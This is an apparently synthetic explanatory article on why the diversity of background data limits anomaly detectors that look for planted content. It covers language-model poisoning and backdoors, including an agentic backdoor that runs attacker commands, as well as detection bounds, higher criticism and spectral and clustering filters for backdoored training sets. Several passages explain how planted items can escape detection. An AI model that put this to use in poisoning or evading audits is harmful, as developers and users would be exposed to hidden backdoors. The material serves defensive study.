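# How the background distribution decides whether planted adversarial content can be detected

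## What planted content is and how anomaly detectors look for it

Planted content is material that an adversary has put among ordinary data, such as a few documents in a language model's training text or a message concealed in a photograph. One of the main ways to look for it is with an anomaly detector, a program that estimates what the ordinary data is like and flags whatever fits that estimate badly. What the detector can find depends on the ordinary data as much as on the planted content, because an item is unusual only relative to the data around it.

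Language models learn from text that developers scrape off the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how much planted text it takes to do damage. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text to create a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Here the trigger was a fixed string and the behaviour was producing gibberish. The backdoor failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

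The poison rate, written ε, is the fraction of a dataset that is planted. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 planted documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments that models read), or about 420,000 out of 260 billion. A model poisoned this way behaves normally without the trigger, so the usual quality tests can easily miss the problem.

Attackers can plant more harmful things than gibberish. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They poisoned only the first stage of training, on web text, and the backdoor survived all the later stages, which were clean. At their lowest poison rate, 0.0005% or 2,500 documents, the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger. That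 figure is rough because it comes from a single training run. Later stages of training are also exposed. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security report, that poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can lead to the same kind of remote code execution.

Detectors look for planted content in four main settings. In backdoor filtering, a defender tries to remove poisoned examples from a training set before they can implant a backdoor. In a training-data audit, auditors try to do the same for the text collections used to train language models, which are so large that people can read only a small fraction of them. In steganography detection, an analyst tries to tell whether an ordinary-looking image or text carries a hidden message. In monitoring, an operator screens a running model's inputs for crafted prompts and its outputs for harmful content.

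### How an anomaly detector works

The designer begins by choosing features, the properties the detector will measure. These might be a document's length, its proportion of symbols, or the activity it produces inside a neural network. The later steps use only these measurements, not the document itself. If a planted document is unusual only in a way the features don't capture, the detector cannot catch it, however good the later steps are.

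Next the detector uses a sample of data to estimate the background distribution, which is the probability distribution of the ordinary data among which the planted content is hidden. The estimate can be as simple as an average and a typical range, or as complex as a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible sentence. One difficulty is that the sample may itself contain planted items. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) lists this among the weaknesses of programs that monitor computer networks for break-ins, because an attacker may be able to train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal.

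The detector then gives each item an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the item looks against the estimate, and flags every item that scores above a chosen threshold. The true positive rate is the share of planted items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise both rates but cannot reduce either, so a defender who wants to catch more planted items usually has to accept more false alarms.

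The last step is to act on the flag. A flagged document might be discarded or sent to a human reader, and a monitor might block a flagged prompt. The choice of action determines which of the two rates matters more.

The filters that developers use to clean web text have nearly the same structure as anomaly detectors, although they are meant to remove junk, not attacks. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) took real web pages with comment sections, simulated an attack by replacing the comments with planted ones, and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training corpus. One filter estimates the probability that a page is in English and keeps the page only if that probability exceeds 0.65. Others apply rules about length, repetition and symbols. Another scores each page's quality and compares the score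 with a threshold that depends on the page's topic.

Only 5.5% of the pages with planted comments survived all the filters, so as a detector the filters had a true positive rate of 94.5%. But only 7.2% of the same kind of page with natural comments survived, so the false positive rate was 92.8%. The filters discarded nearly every page, almost regardless of whether it contained planted text. A high true positive rate on its own is therefore little evidence that a detector can tell planted items from ordinary ones.

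Axelsson's article distinguishes anomaly detection from signature detection, in which the defender decides beforehand what bad behaviour looks like and searches for exactly that, as a virus scanner does with a list of known viruses. Signature detection is older and needs no estimate of what is ordinary. It works well against known attacks but badly against new ones, and somebody has to keep the list up to date. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, some planted documents imitated chat transcripts, and a filter could search for the formatting. Others were plain prose with no such mark, and these generally produced the stronger backdoor, so a defender can't count on attackers using the searchable kind. Anomaly detection might catch an attack that nobody has described yet, but whether it does depends on the background.

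### The arithmetic of rare items

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 100 are planted, and a detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the planted documents and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary ones. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged documents are planted.

In general, writing TPR and FPR for the two rates, the share of flagged items that are really planted is

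ε × TPR / (ε × TPR + (1 − ε) × FPR).

When ε is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless the false positive rate is tiny as well. Improving the detector in different ways makes this plain:

| True positive rate | False positive rate | Planted items flagged | Ordinary items flagged | Share of flags that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
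| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

Catching every last planted document barely changes the list. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold turns it into something a person could work through.

Axelsson pressed this point in computer security, starting with a medical example. If a test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess far higher because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation that logs 1,000,000 records a day and suffers two break-ins, each of which touches ten records. Even a detector that never misses needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1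 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Research on operators in power stations and other plants suggested that most people have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half of its warnings are false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit such systems more than missed break-ins do.

Axelsson also expected the problem to get worse, since computers would produce ever more records while break-ins would probably not keep pace. Training data seems to be going the same way. Souly and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough across the range of corpus sizes they tested. If that holds for any corpus size, an attacker doesn't need to keep ε constant, and it can shrink as corpora grow. For their largest model, the planted share was 0.00016%. If we treat that as a share of documents, which is only roughly right, the detector with the 90% and 1% rates would flag around 7,000 ordinary documents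 for each planted one it flags.

This many false alarms would be hopeless if a person had to read each flagged document. They may be tolerable if the defender simply deletes the flagged documents, because a developer with billions of documents can often do without 1% of them. The main problem for a filter that deletes is the planted documents it misses. Hu and colleagues argue that filters against their attack would need near-perfect recall (the true positive rate), and the figures support this. A filter that catches 90% of 2,500 planted documents leaves 250, which was enough for the gibberish backdoor. The conclusion about false alarms therefore applies to audits and monitors whose flags somebody must investigate, and less directly to automatic filtering.

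Even with deletion, false alarms can still do harm, because they fall on unusual documents that a developer may want to keep. These include texts in less common languages or odd formats, and texts about subjects that few people write about.

### Diversity and overlap

False alarms come from ordinary items that happen to look strange, and their number depends on how the ordinary data is spread. A background is homogeneous if it varies little in the features that the detector measures, and heterogeneous if it varies a lot. In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, a review of how statisticians handle varied data, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write the parameter that describes unit r (a person, a website, a group) as θ_r = θ_0 + δ_r, where θ_0 is common to all units and δ_r is that unit's departure from it. Homogeneity means that every δ_r is zero. They insist that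 an analyst say which component of the data is supposed to vary, because the same units can agree in one respect and differ in another. For example, a web corpus filtered for English varies widely in subject matter but little in language, so a page in Finnish would stand out in it but a page about an obscure hobby would not.

Planted content can be easier to find in homogeneous data than in heterogeneous data. Consider a hypothetical detector that uses only document length. A planted document of 600 words would stand out among weather bulletins of 190 to 210 words, but its length would not distinguish it in a web crawl where lengths run continuously from 50 to 5,000 words.

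But now suppose half the crawl is short posts, all under 100 words, and half is long articles, all over 3,000. This background is far more varied than the bulletins, yet the 600-word document sits alone in the gap between the two groups. Whether a detector flags it depends on how the detector models normal lengths. A detector that stored only the average length and the typical distance from it would miss the document, which is closer to the average than almost everything else. A detector that learned where the lengths actually fall would flag it. Even the bulletins, the most uniform of the three backgrounds, would hide a planted document of 200 words.

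The triggers that Hu and colleagues used raise the same issue in real data. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text. The other was a kind of file path that could appear on a user's machine during normal work. Both went into the same corpus of web text, so the diversity around them was the same. But the string distinguishes its documents from all ordinary ones for any detector whose features register it, while the file path gives a detector very little to use.

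These cases suggest two explanations for a detector's failures. Diversity itself may hide planted content, or it may matter only because it makes overlap more likely, meaning that enough ordinary items share the planted items' values on the measured features. Overlap certainly limits what any detector can achieve. It may not explain every failure, though, because a real detector has to learn the background from a limited sample, and a varied background should take more data to learn than a uniform one. Diversity could then make detection harder even where planted and ordinary items never overlap. If the problem is overlap, a defender needs a better feature, one on which planted and ordinary items differ. If the background is merely hard to learn, the defender needs to collect more clean data or split the data into narrower groups and learn each one separately.

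## How overlap with the background limits any detector

To isolate the effect of overlap, suppose the defender knows exactly how often each feature value occurs among ordinary items and among planted ones, and uses the best possible test. Any planted items that still get through do so because they overlap with the background.

Let P be the background distribution and Q the distribution of the planted items. An item picked at random from the collection then follows the mixture

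(1 − ε)P + εQ,

which means that it comes from Q with probability ε and from P otherwise. Statisticians call this a sparse mixture when ε is small. It turns up well outside security: Cai and Wu (2012), in *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures*, mention early signs of a disease outbreak and faint patterns in the cosmic microwave background.

The running example is a collection of 10,000 items, about 20 of them planted, so ε = 0.002. The detector measures a single feature. Ordinary values follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and a planted value is an ordinary value with 3 added. The example has two versions that differ only in the background's standard deviation, which is 1 in the first and 3 in the second.

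### Judging items one at a time

The likelihood ratio of a value x is q(x)/p(x), where q and p are the densities of Q and P. It measures how much more common x is among planted items than among ordinary ones. The likelihood ratio test flags every item whose ratio exceeds a cutoff. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same false positive rate has a higher true positive rate.

In the example, the ratio is exp(3x − 4.5) when the standard deviation is 1 and exp(x/3 − 0.5) when it is 3. Both rise with x, so the best possible test is a cutoff on x. A value of 4 is about 1,800 times as common among planted items as among ordinary ones in the narrow background, but only 2.3 times as common in the wide one. Since only one item in 500 is planted, an item needs a ratio of 499 before it is as likely to be planted as not. The ratio reaches 499 at x = 3.6 in the narrow background but only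 at about x = 20 in the wide one, where practically no item of either kind falls.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best test catches 15 of the 20 planted items (75%) in the narrow background and about 2 (9%) in the wide one. In each case, it also flags roughly 100 ordinary items.

The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. A detector flags the values in some set A, so its true positive rate is Q(A) and its false positive rate is P(A). The true positive rate therefore can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV, whatever cutoff the detector uses. Cai and Wu express the same fact in terms of mistakes. If you add the share of planted items missed to the share of ordinary items flagged, the smallest sum any test can achieve is 1 − TV. For two normal distributions of equal spread whose means lie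 d standard deviations apart, TV is 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Background standard deviation | TV between P and Q | Planted items caught at a 1% false positive rate | Share of flags that are planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 75% | 13% |
| 1.5 | 0.68 | 37% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.38 | 9% | 2% |

The cap is well above what any detector can achieve when false alarms have to be rare. At a standard deviation of 3 and a 1% false positive rate, the cap allows a true positive rate of 39%, but the best test reaches only 9%. A detector reaches the full 0.38 only with a cutoff of 1.5, where it catches 69% of the planted items and flags about 3,100 ordinary ones.

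Real anomaly detectors do worse than this because they have an estimate of P but not of Q. If the direction of the shift is unknown, a detector has to flag unusually low values as well as unusually high ones. In the example, this lowers the share caught from 75% to 66% in the narrow background and from 9% to 6% in the wide one, which is a small loss compared with the effect of the background itself.

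All these figures are for one feature, which the defender chooses. TV obeys the data-processing inequality, which says that passing two distributions through the same function can't increase the distance between them. *Tight Lower Bound for Linear Sketches of Moments* (2013) uses this inequality in a proof about compressing data. Reducing each document to its length, for instance, can remove differences between planted and ordinary documents but can't add any. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (Kotekal, 2021) raises the same problem for any method that reduces complex data to a single score. The limit computed from the score may not be the limit for the original data, and there may be no single score that loses no information. So a small TV on one feature doesn't show that the planted items are undetectable.

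### Judging the whole collection

A defender can also ask whether the collection contains any planted items, without identifying them. This is often easier, because weak evidence from many items adds up. The answer might be enough for an auditor deciding whether to trust a dataset.

The test now compares 10,000 draws from P with 10,000 draws from the mixture. To bound what it can achieve, start with the chi-square divergence of Q from P, written χ², which is the average of (q(x)/p(x) − 1)² over ordinary items. The mixture's density ratio to P differs from 1 by only ε(q(x)/p(x) − 1), so its divergence from P is ε²χ². For independent items, one plus the divergence multiplies from item to item, and the divergence for the whole collection comes to

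(1 + ε²χ²)^n − 1.

Half the square root of that number is an upper limit on TV, as *Statistical and Computational Limits for Cumulant Tensor Inference* (2026) derives from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. (Work on hidden messages mostly uses a related measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence.)

For normal distributions d standard deviations apart, χ² = exp(d²) − 1. In the wide background d is 1, so χ² is 1.72. The divergence for the whole collection of 10,000 items is then 0.071, and TV is at most 0.13. For any test the defender runs, the chance of an alarm on a planted collection therefore exceeds the chance of a false alarm on a clean one by at most 0.13. A test that flags 5% of clean collections will catch no more than 18% of planted ones.

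In the narrow background, χ² is about 8,100, which puts the bound far above 1, so it rules nothing out. That alone doesn't show that detection is possible, but a very simple test does. The defender counts the items above 4 and raises the alarm if there are two or more. A clean collection has 0.3 such items on average, and the 20 planted items add another 3.2. The test flags about 86% of planted collections and 4% of clean ones.

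Detection depends heavily on which property of the collection the defender tests. The planted items raise the collection's average by 0.006, which is only 0.6 times the average's random error even in the narrow background, so a test of the average with a 5% false alarm rate would catch around 15% of planted collections.

The successful test still doesn't clean the data, because deleting everything above 4 removes only about 3 of the 20 planted items. In this example, a defender can be fairly sure that the collection is poisoned but have no good way to tell which items are responsible.

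### The boundary for rare, weak signals

*Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes exactly where detection of this kind becomes possible, building on earlier results by Yuri Ingster and by Jin. The planted fraction is ε = n^(−β), with β between 1/2 and 1, and the shift is √(2r log n) standard deviations, with r between 0 and 1 and log the natural logarithm. Planted items become rarer as β increases, and the shift becomes stronger as r increases. These ranges cover the hard cases, because with β above 1/2 there are too few planted items to move the average noticeably, and with r below 1 a typical planted item is less extreme than the most extreme ordinary one.

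The detection boundary is

ρ*(β) = β − 1/2, when β is at most 3/4

ρ*(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))², when β is above 3/4.

As n grows, the error rates of the best test shrink to zero if r is above ρ*(β), and every test becomes no better than guessing if r is below it.

The formula comes from choosing the best place to count. Suppose the defender counts items above √(2q log n) for some q between r and 1. Ignoring factors that grow slowly, about n^(1 − q) ordinary items exceed that value, and their number fluctuates by the square root of that. The planted items add about n^(1 − β − (√q − √r)²). Dividing the planted count by the fluctuation gives n raised to the power

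(1 + q)/2 − β − (√q − √r)².

Detection works if this power is positive for some q. When r is below 1/4, the best choice is q = 4r, which puts the cutoff at twice the planted shift. Planted items are most common at the shift itself, but beyond it ordinary items become rarer much faster than planted ones do. When r is 1/4 or more, the best cutoff is near √(2 log n), roughly where ordinary items run out. Requiring a positive power in each case gives the two parts of the formula.

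The running example has β = 0.67, which puts the boundary at r = 0.17, or a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The narrow background gives r = 0.49, well above the boundary, and the best cutoff is about 4.3, close to the 4 used earlier. The wide background gives r = 0.05, well below the boundary, and even at the best cutoff the planted items add about 3 to a count that fluctuates by 15.

Picking out the individual planted items takes a stronger signal than detecting that some are present. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review of this work, *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, gives the condition as r greater than β, which in the example means a shift of more than 3.5 standard deviations. The narrow background's shift of 3 is large enough to detect the presence of planted items but too small to identify them individually.

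The boundary also shows how the size of the training set affects detection. Suppose an attacker always plants 250 documents, the number that was enough in the experiments by Souly and colleagues. In a corpus of a million documents, the boundary is at a shift of about 1.7 standard deviations. In a corpus of a billion, it is at 3.1, and singling out the planted documents takes a shift of 5.5. These figures are rough, since the theory describes what happens as n goes to infinity. They suggest that when the corpus grows a thousandfold, the shift needed for detection less than doubles, even though ε falls by a factor of a thousand.

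The likelihood ratio test needs to know β and r, and a defender normally knows neither. Donoho and Jin's answer is a statistic called higher criticism, after an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young researcher runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 of them are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes that comparison at every level α and keeps the largest discrepancy:

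HC = max over α of √n × (share of items significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without knowing how many items are planted or how far they have shifted. Donoho and Jin simulated a million items with 1,000 planted at a shift of about 2, and the scores of planted and clean collections separated well over 100 runs. A test that looks only at the most extreme item is weaker. It matches the boundary when β is 3/4 or more, but misses detectable signals when β is lower and planted items are more numerous.

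Close to the boundary, planted content can be detectable in theory but not in any real dataset. For one such setting (r = 0.05, β = 1/2), Donoho and Jin computed an expected signal of 1.6 against a noise level of 2.3 at a million items. At ten billion items the signal was 2.3, still below the noise level of 2.5.

Cai, Jeng and Jin (2011), in *Optimal Detection of Heterogeneous and Heteroscedastic Mixtures*, let the planted items have a spread of their own. Write τ for the planted items' standard deviation divided by the background's. For sparse signals the boundary becomes

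(2 − τ²)(β − 1/2), when τ² is below 2 and β is at most 1 − τ²/4

(1 − τ√(1 − β))² otherwise, or zero if τ√(1 − β) is above 1.

Setting τ = 1 recovers the earlier formula. In the running example, the test needs a shift of 2.4 background standard deviations when the planted items are half as varied as the background, 1.8 when they are equally varied, and 0.6 when they are one and a half times as varied. Above a τ of about 1.75, the test needs no shift because the spread of the planted items is enough to detect them. An attacker therefore benefits from planting items that vary less than ordinary ones, until they become duplicates, which a defender can search for directly.

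Widening the background can make planted items harder to detect in two ways. Suppose the planted items keep a standard deviation of 1 around the value 3 while the background's standard deviation grows from 1 to 3. The planted items' shift falls from 3 background standard deviations to 1, and the shift needed for detection rises from 1.8 to 2.5.

### What an undetected fraction can do

Some planted items will pass any test, so it matters how much harm they can do. Robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly corrupted data, has a precise answer for one simple kind of harm, moving the estimated mean. In this setting, an adversary corrupts a fraction ε of a sample, and the statistician tries to recover the mean of the original distribution.

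The achievable error depends on what the statistician can assume about the background's tails. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) gives the two standard rates. The error is of order ε√log(1/ε) if the tails are light, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, and of order √ε if the statistician knows only that the variance is bounded. At ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors, these are 0.021 and 0.1 standard deviations, so the error is nearly five times larger under the weaker assumption. The survey *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) calls this increase inherent, so neither a better algorithm nor more data will remove it.

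The reason is again overlap, this time between two possible backgrounds. If their TV is about ε, an adversary who controls a fraction ε of the items can make samples from them look alike. When the only assumption is a bounded variance, an honest background might have 1% of its items 10 standard deviations out, because they add just 0.01 × 10² = 1 to the variance in those units. If an adversary plants items there instead, they pull the mean by 0.1 standard deviations, and the statistician can't tell them from the background's own tail. In a normal distribution, the top 1% begins at 2.3 standard deviations, so 1% of the items can blend in only if they stay roughly that close, which limits their pull on the mean to about 0.02 standard deviations.

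Knowing only that the background's first k moments (averages of the value's powers up to the k-th) are bounded gives intermediate protection. For a planted fraction ε, *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability* (2020) gives an error of order ε^(1 − 1/k) under this condition, which is about 0.03 when ε is 1% and k = 4. The background's width matters as well as its tails. In *Statistically Optimal Robust Mean and Covariance Estimation for Anisotropic Gaussians* (2023), the effect of contamination is proportional to the background's standard deviation in its widest direction, so tripling that spread lets the same planted fraction move the estimate three times as far.

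These results are about the mean, and a backdoor doesn't have to shift any mean. They matter here mostly because the same theory led to spectral filters, which search a training set for suspicious directions of variation.

### Four kinds of heterogeneity

So far the varied background has been a wide bell curve. Data can also fall into many clusters, have a long tail of rare items, or differ from the data the defender used to build the detector. These three kinds of variation are common and have quite different effects.

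The table uses the running example to compare the effects of wide spread, clusters and long tails in the background distribution P. In every row, a planted item is an ordinary item with 3 added, and the false positive rate is 1%. One detector uses the likelihood ratio, and the other flags the highest values, as a simple anomaly detector would.

| Background | Overall standard deviation | Caught by the ideal test | Caught by flagging the highest values |
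|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 75% | 75% |
| Normal, standard deviation 3 | 3 | 9% | 9% |
| Ten clusters, 20 apart | 57 | 75% | 10% |
| Ten clusters, 3 apart | 8.7 | 11% | 11% |
| Long tail | 2.4 | 63% | 1.5% |

Each cluster is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When the clusters are 20 apart, a shifted item lands in the empty space beside its own cluster, and the ideal test detects it as easily as in the narrow background. When they are 3 apart, a shifted item lands in the middle of the next cluster. Only shifted items from the last cluster land in empty space, and TV drops to 0.1. The background with widely separated clusters has by far the largest standard deviation in the table, yet shifted items are no harder to detect there than in the narrow background if the test uses the cluster locations. Diversity itself therefore does not limit the ideal test.

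In the long-tailed background, 95% of the items have a standard deviation of 1 and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 10. The ideal test still does fairly well because it flags values between about 2.5 and 5.2, where planted items are common and ordinary ones are not. Flagging the highest values fails almost completely because the 5% of unusual but legitimate items fill the top of the ranking, above the planted items. Ranking items by how improbable they are under the background distribution fails in the same way. Bi and colleagues warn in their review that a poisoning defence can mistake harmless subgroups for an attack.

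Long tails also undermine tests of the whole collection. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro, 2018) shows that higher criticism no longer reaches the detection boundary when the background has power-law tails. A scan statistic, which searches for an interval holding more items than expected, still reaches it. The likely reason is that the extremes of such a background contain almost no evidence. If the density falls as the fourth power of distance, then at x = 30 a shift of 3 makes planted items only (30/27)⁴ ≈ 1.5 times as common as ordinary ones, and the ratio gets closer to 1 further out. In a normal background, the ratio grows without limit. With power-law tails, the defender therefore has to look for a bump nearer the middle.

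Higher criticism can also be suboptimal when some measurements are more informative than others. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistics for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (2023) considers comparisons between two large tables of counts, in which cells with larger totals can reveal smaller differences. Higher criticism is optimal in this setting only with an added threshold.

The remaining kind of heterogeneity is a mismatch between P and the background the defender assumed. The more a test relies on the far tail, the more accurately the defender has to know that tail. Suppose the defender assumes a standard deviation of 1 but the true value is 1.2. The error is moderate for single items, where a cutoff meant to flag 1% of ordinary items flags 2.6%. But the test that counted items above 4 becomes useless. A clean collection now has 4.3 such items on average, more than the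 3.5 expected from a planted collection under the original assumption, and the test raises a false alarm on 93% of clean collections.

Such mismatches are common in practice. Donoho and Jin's review discusses gene-activity studies in which the scores of unaffected genes did not follow their theoretical distribution, possibly because of unsuspected variation between genes. Their remedy was to rescale the scores using the scores' own mean and standard deviation. Huang (2020), in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, drops the assumption of a known background and compares the collection with a second sample. For a family of bell-shaped distributions, a two-sample version of higher criticism performs as well as the likelihood ratio test, to a first approximation. Detection can therefore work without knowing P in advance, provided that the second sample comes from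 the same background.

### Spread in directions the planted content does not use

Real detectors measure many features, and planted content may change only a few of them. Add a second feature y to the narrow version of the example. Among ordinary items y is normal with standard deviation s, independent of x, and the planted items leave it alone. The likelihood ratio of the pair is

[q(x) × p(y)] / [p(x) × p(y)] = q(x)/p(x).

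The factor for y cancels for any value of s, so the ideal test catches 75% of the planted items at a 1% false positive rate whether s is 1 or 1,000.

A detector that doesn't know which direction matters lacks this immunity. If s is 10 and the detector scores items by their plain distance from the centre, y dominates the score, and the true positive rate falls to barely above the 1% expected by chance.

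A second feature can make planted items much easier to detect, even against the wide background. Suppose that x has a standard deviation of 3 because it is the sum of two independent parts, with standard deviations of 1 and √8, and that y measures the larger part exactly. Planted items still have 3 added to x alone. A detector that uses only x catches 9% of them, while one that uses x − y, which has a standard deviation of 1, catches 75%. Comparing each item with a narrower group of similar items helps in the same way, because group membership explains part of the spread.

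For several features at once, let δ be the vector of shifts and Σ the background's covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. If both distributions are normal with the same Σ, the ideal test depends only on

d² = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ,

and at a 1% false positive rate it catches a share Φ(d − 2.33) of the planted items. Variation hides planted content to the extent that it lies along δ and the other features can't account for it.

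The defender has to know Σ to use this, and here irrelevant variety does make the task harder. With 10,000 clean items and one feature of standard deviation 1, the typical error in the estimated mean is 0.01. With 1,000 such features, the combined error is about 0.32. Learning how the features vary together is harder still. For normal data, the guarantee in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* includes an error term of about √(d²/n), where d is now the number of features, so with 1,000 features the guarantee is useful only with a sample of well over a million items.

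## Outlier filters for backdoored training sets

Much of the early work on filtering backdoored data dealt with image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. In the usual attack, the adversary takes pictures from one class, adds a trigger and relabels them as another class, called the target class. The target class then contains a large group of ordinary images and a small group of planted ones. A network trained on this data assigns any picture with the trigger to the target class. From here on, ε means the planted share of the target class, not of the whole dataset.

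The defender often has no clean sample for comparison, so three widely used filters (activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE) train a network on the suspect data, including any backdoored examples, and use its internal activations as features. Raw pixels work badly because ordinary pictures vary too much. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) separated planted from ordinary images of handwritten digits with 58.6% accuracy when they clustered the raw images and 99.97% when they clustered the network's activations. Activations likely work better because the trigger predicts the label very well, so training strengthens the network's response to it.

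All three filters rely on planted and ordinary items forming distinct groups in some internal layer of the network. This property is called latent separability, and *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) lists it among the assumptions behind existing defences.

### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues pass every training image through the trained network and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output. They group the images by label and compress each image's activations to ten numbers. Then they use k-means to split each class into two clusters, assigning each image to the cluster whose average is closest. In a poisoned class, one cluster should hold the ordinary images and the other the planted ones.

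K-means returns two clusters whether or not anything is planted, so the defender still has to decide if either is suspicious. Chen and colleagues tried three tests:

- Train a new network without one of the clusters and let it classify the images left out. Ordinary images mostly get their own label back, while planted ones mostly get the label of the class they came from.
- Compare the sizes of the clusters. A planted cluster should be small, whereas clean classes split more evenly, at worst 70 to 30.
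- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how cleanly the two clusters separate. Most poisoned classes scored at least 0.15 and no clean class scored above 0.11, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.

They recommend the first test, although it requires training another network. In varied data, a clean class with one common subtype and one rare subtype could look poisoned under the size test.

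The filter found every planted image in a set of traffic signs and, in a first trial on text, every planted film review. (Others have since tried such filters on programs, for example in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025).) Later results were less favourable. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that planted images are hard to separate from ordinary ones in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, when the trigger is a single pixel. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the silhouette scores of clean image sets overlapped those of sets containing backdoored images, and many clean sets scored higher.

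### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a direction instead of a cluster. For each class, their filter:

1. takes each image's activations from a late layer of the network, which gives a vector of numbers per image;
2. subtracts the class average from every vector;
3. finds the direction in which the vectors vary most (the top singular vector);
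4. scores each image by the square of its distance from the average along that direction;
5. deletes the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of planted images the defender expects.

The defender then trains a new network on what is left.

The filter works if the planted images themselves create the direction of greatest variation. Let Δ be the distance between the average ordinary vector and the average planted vector. The average of the whole class lies on the line between them, at a distance εΔ from the ordinary average and (1 − ε)Δ from the planted one. The two groups' offsets from the class average therefore contribute a variance of

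(1 − ε)(εΔ)² + ε((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ².

All of this extra variance lies along the line joining the two averages. Perpendicular to that line, the planted images add nothing beyond their own scatter. If ε(1 − ε)Δ² is greater than the largest variance of the ordinary images in any direction, the top singular vector points roughly from the ordinary images to the planted ones, and the planted images get the highest scores. If it is smaller, the top singular vector usually follows some natural variation and the scores have little to do with planting. (Strictly, any natural variance along the planted direction counts towards the total too, so the requirement is a little weaker when ordinary images already vary that way.)

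Measurements by Tran and colleagues on CIFAR-10 fit this account. They recorded the top singular values of a class, which measure its spread in its widest directions. For clean bird images, the largest was 1,194. After they added images of planes labelled as birds, the largest was 1,613 and the second largest was 1,207, as one would expect if the planted images had introduced a new widest direction and the old one had become the second widest. Similarly, planting car images in the cat class raised the largest value from 1,017 to 1,884, and the second largest was then 1,031.

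Being the widest direction isn't quite enough, because the planted images must also lie beyond nearly all the ordinary ones along it. Tran and colleagues prove that this holds if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of both groups in every direction. The filter can then separate the groups with a cutoff that fewer than a fraction ε of the ordinary images exceed and fewer than a fraction ε of the planted images fall below.

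The proof has two steps. First, the variance along the top direction v is at least ε(1 − ε)Δ², because the planted direction alone has that much. It is also at most σ² + ε(1 − ε)(v·Δ)², where v·Δ is the distance between the two averages as measured along v. Combining these with the condition gives (v·Δ)² ≥ ⅔Δ² ≥ 4σ²/ε, so along v the averages are at least 2σ/√ε apart. Second, Chebyshev's inequality says that at most a fraction ε of any group lies more than σ/√ε from its average. The gap therefore has room for the spread of both groups, approximately. (Tran and colleagues call their constants somewhat arbitrary.)

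The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because Chebyshev's inequality allows for very long tails. With ε at 5%, the condition requires a separation of 11 standard deviations, but a much smaller separation is enough for bell-shaped groups.

### Classes with natural subtypes

In a class of 5,000 images with 250 planted, ε = 5%. If Δ = 5 and the planted images scatter around their own average as much as ordinary images do around theirs, the planted images add 0.05 × 0.95 × 25 ≈ 1.2 to the variance along their direction.

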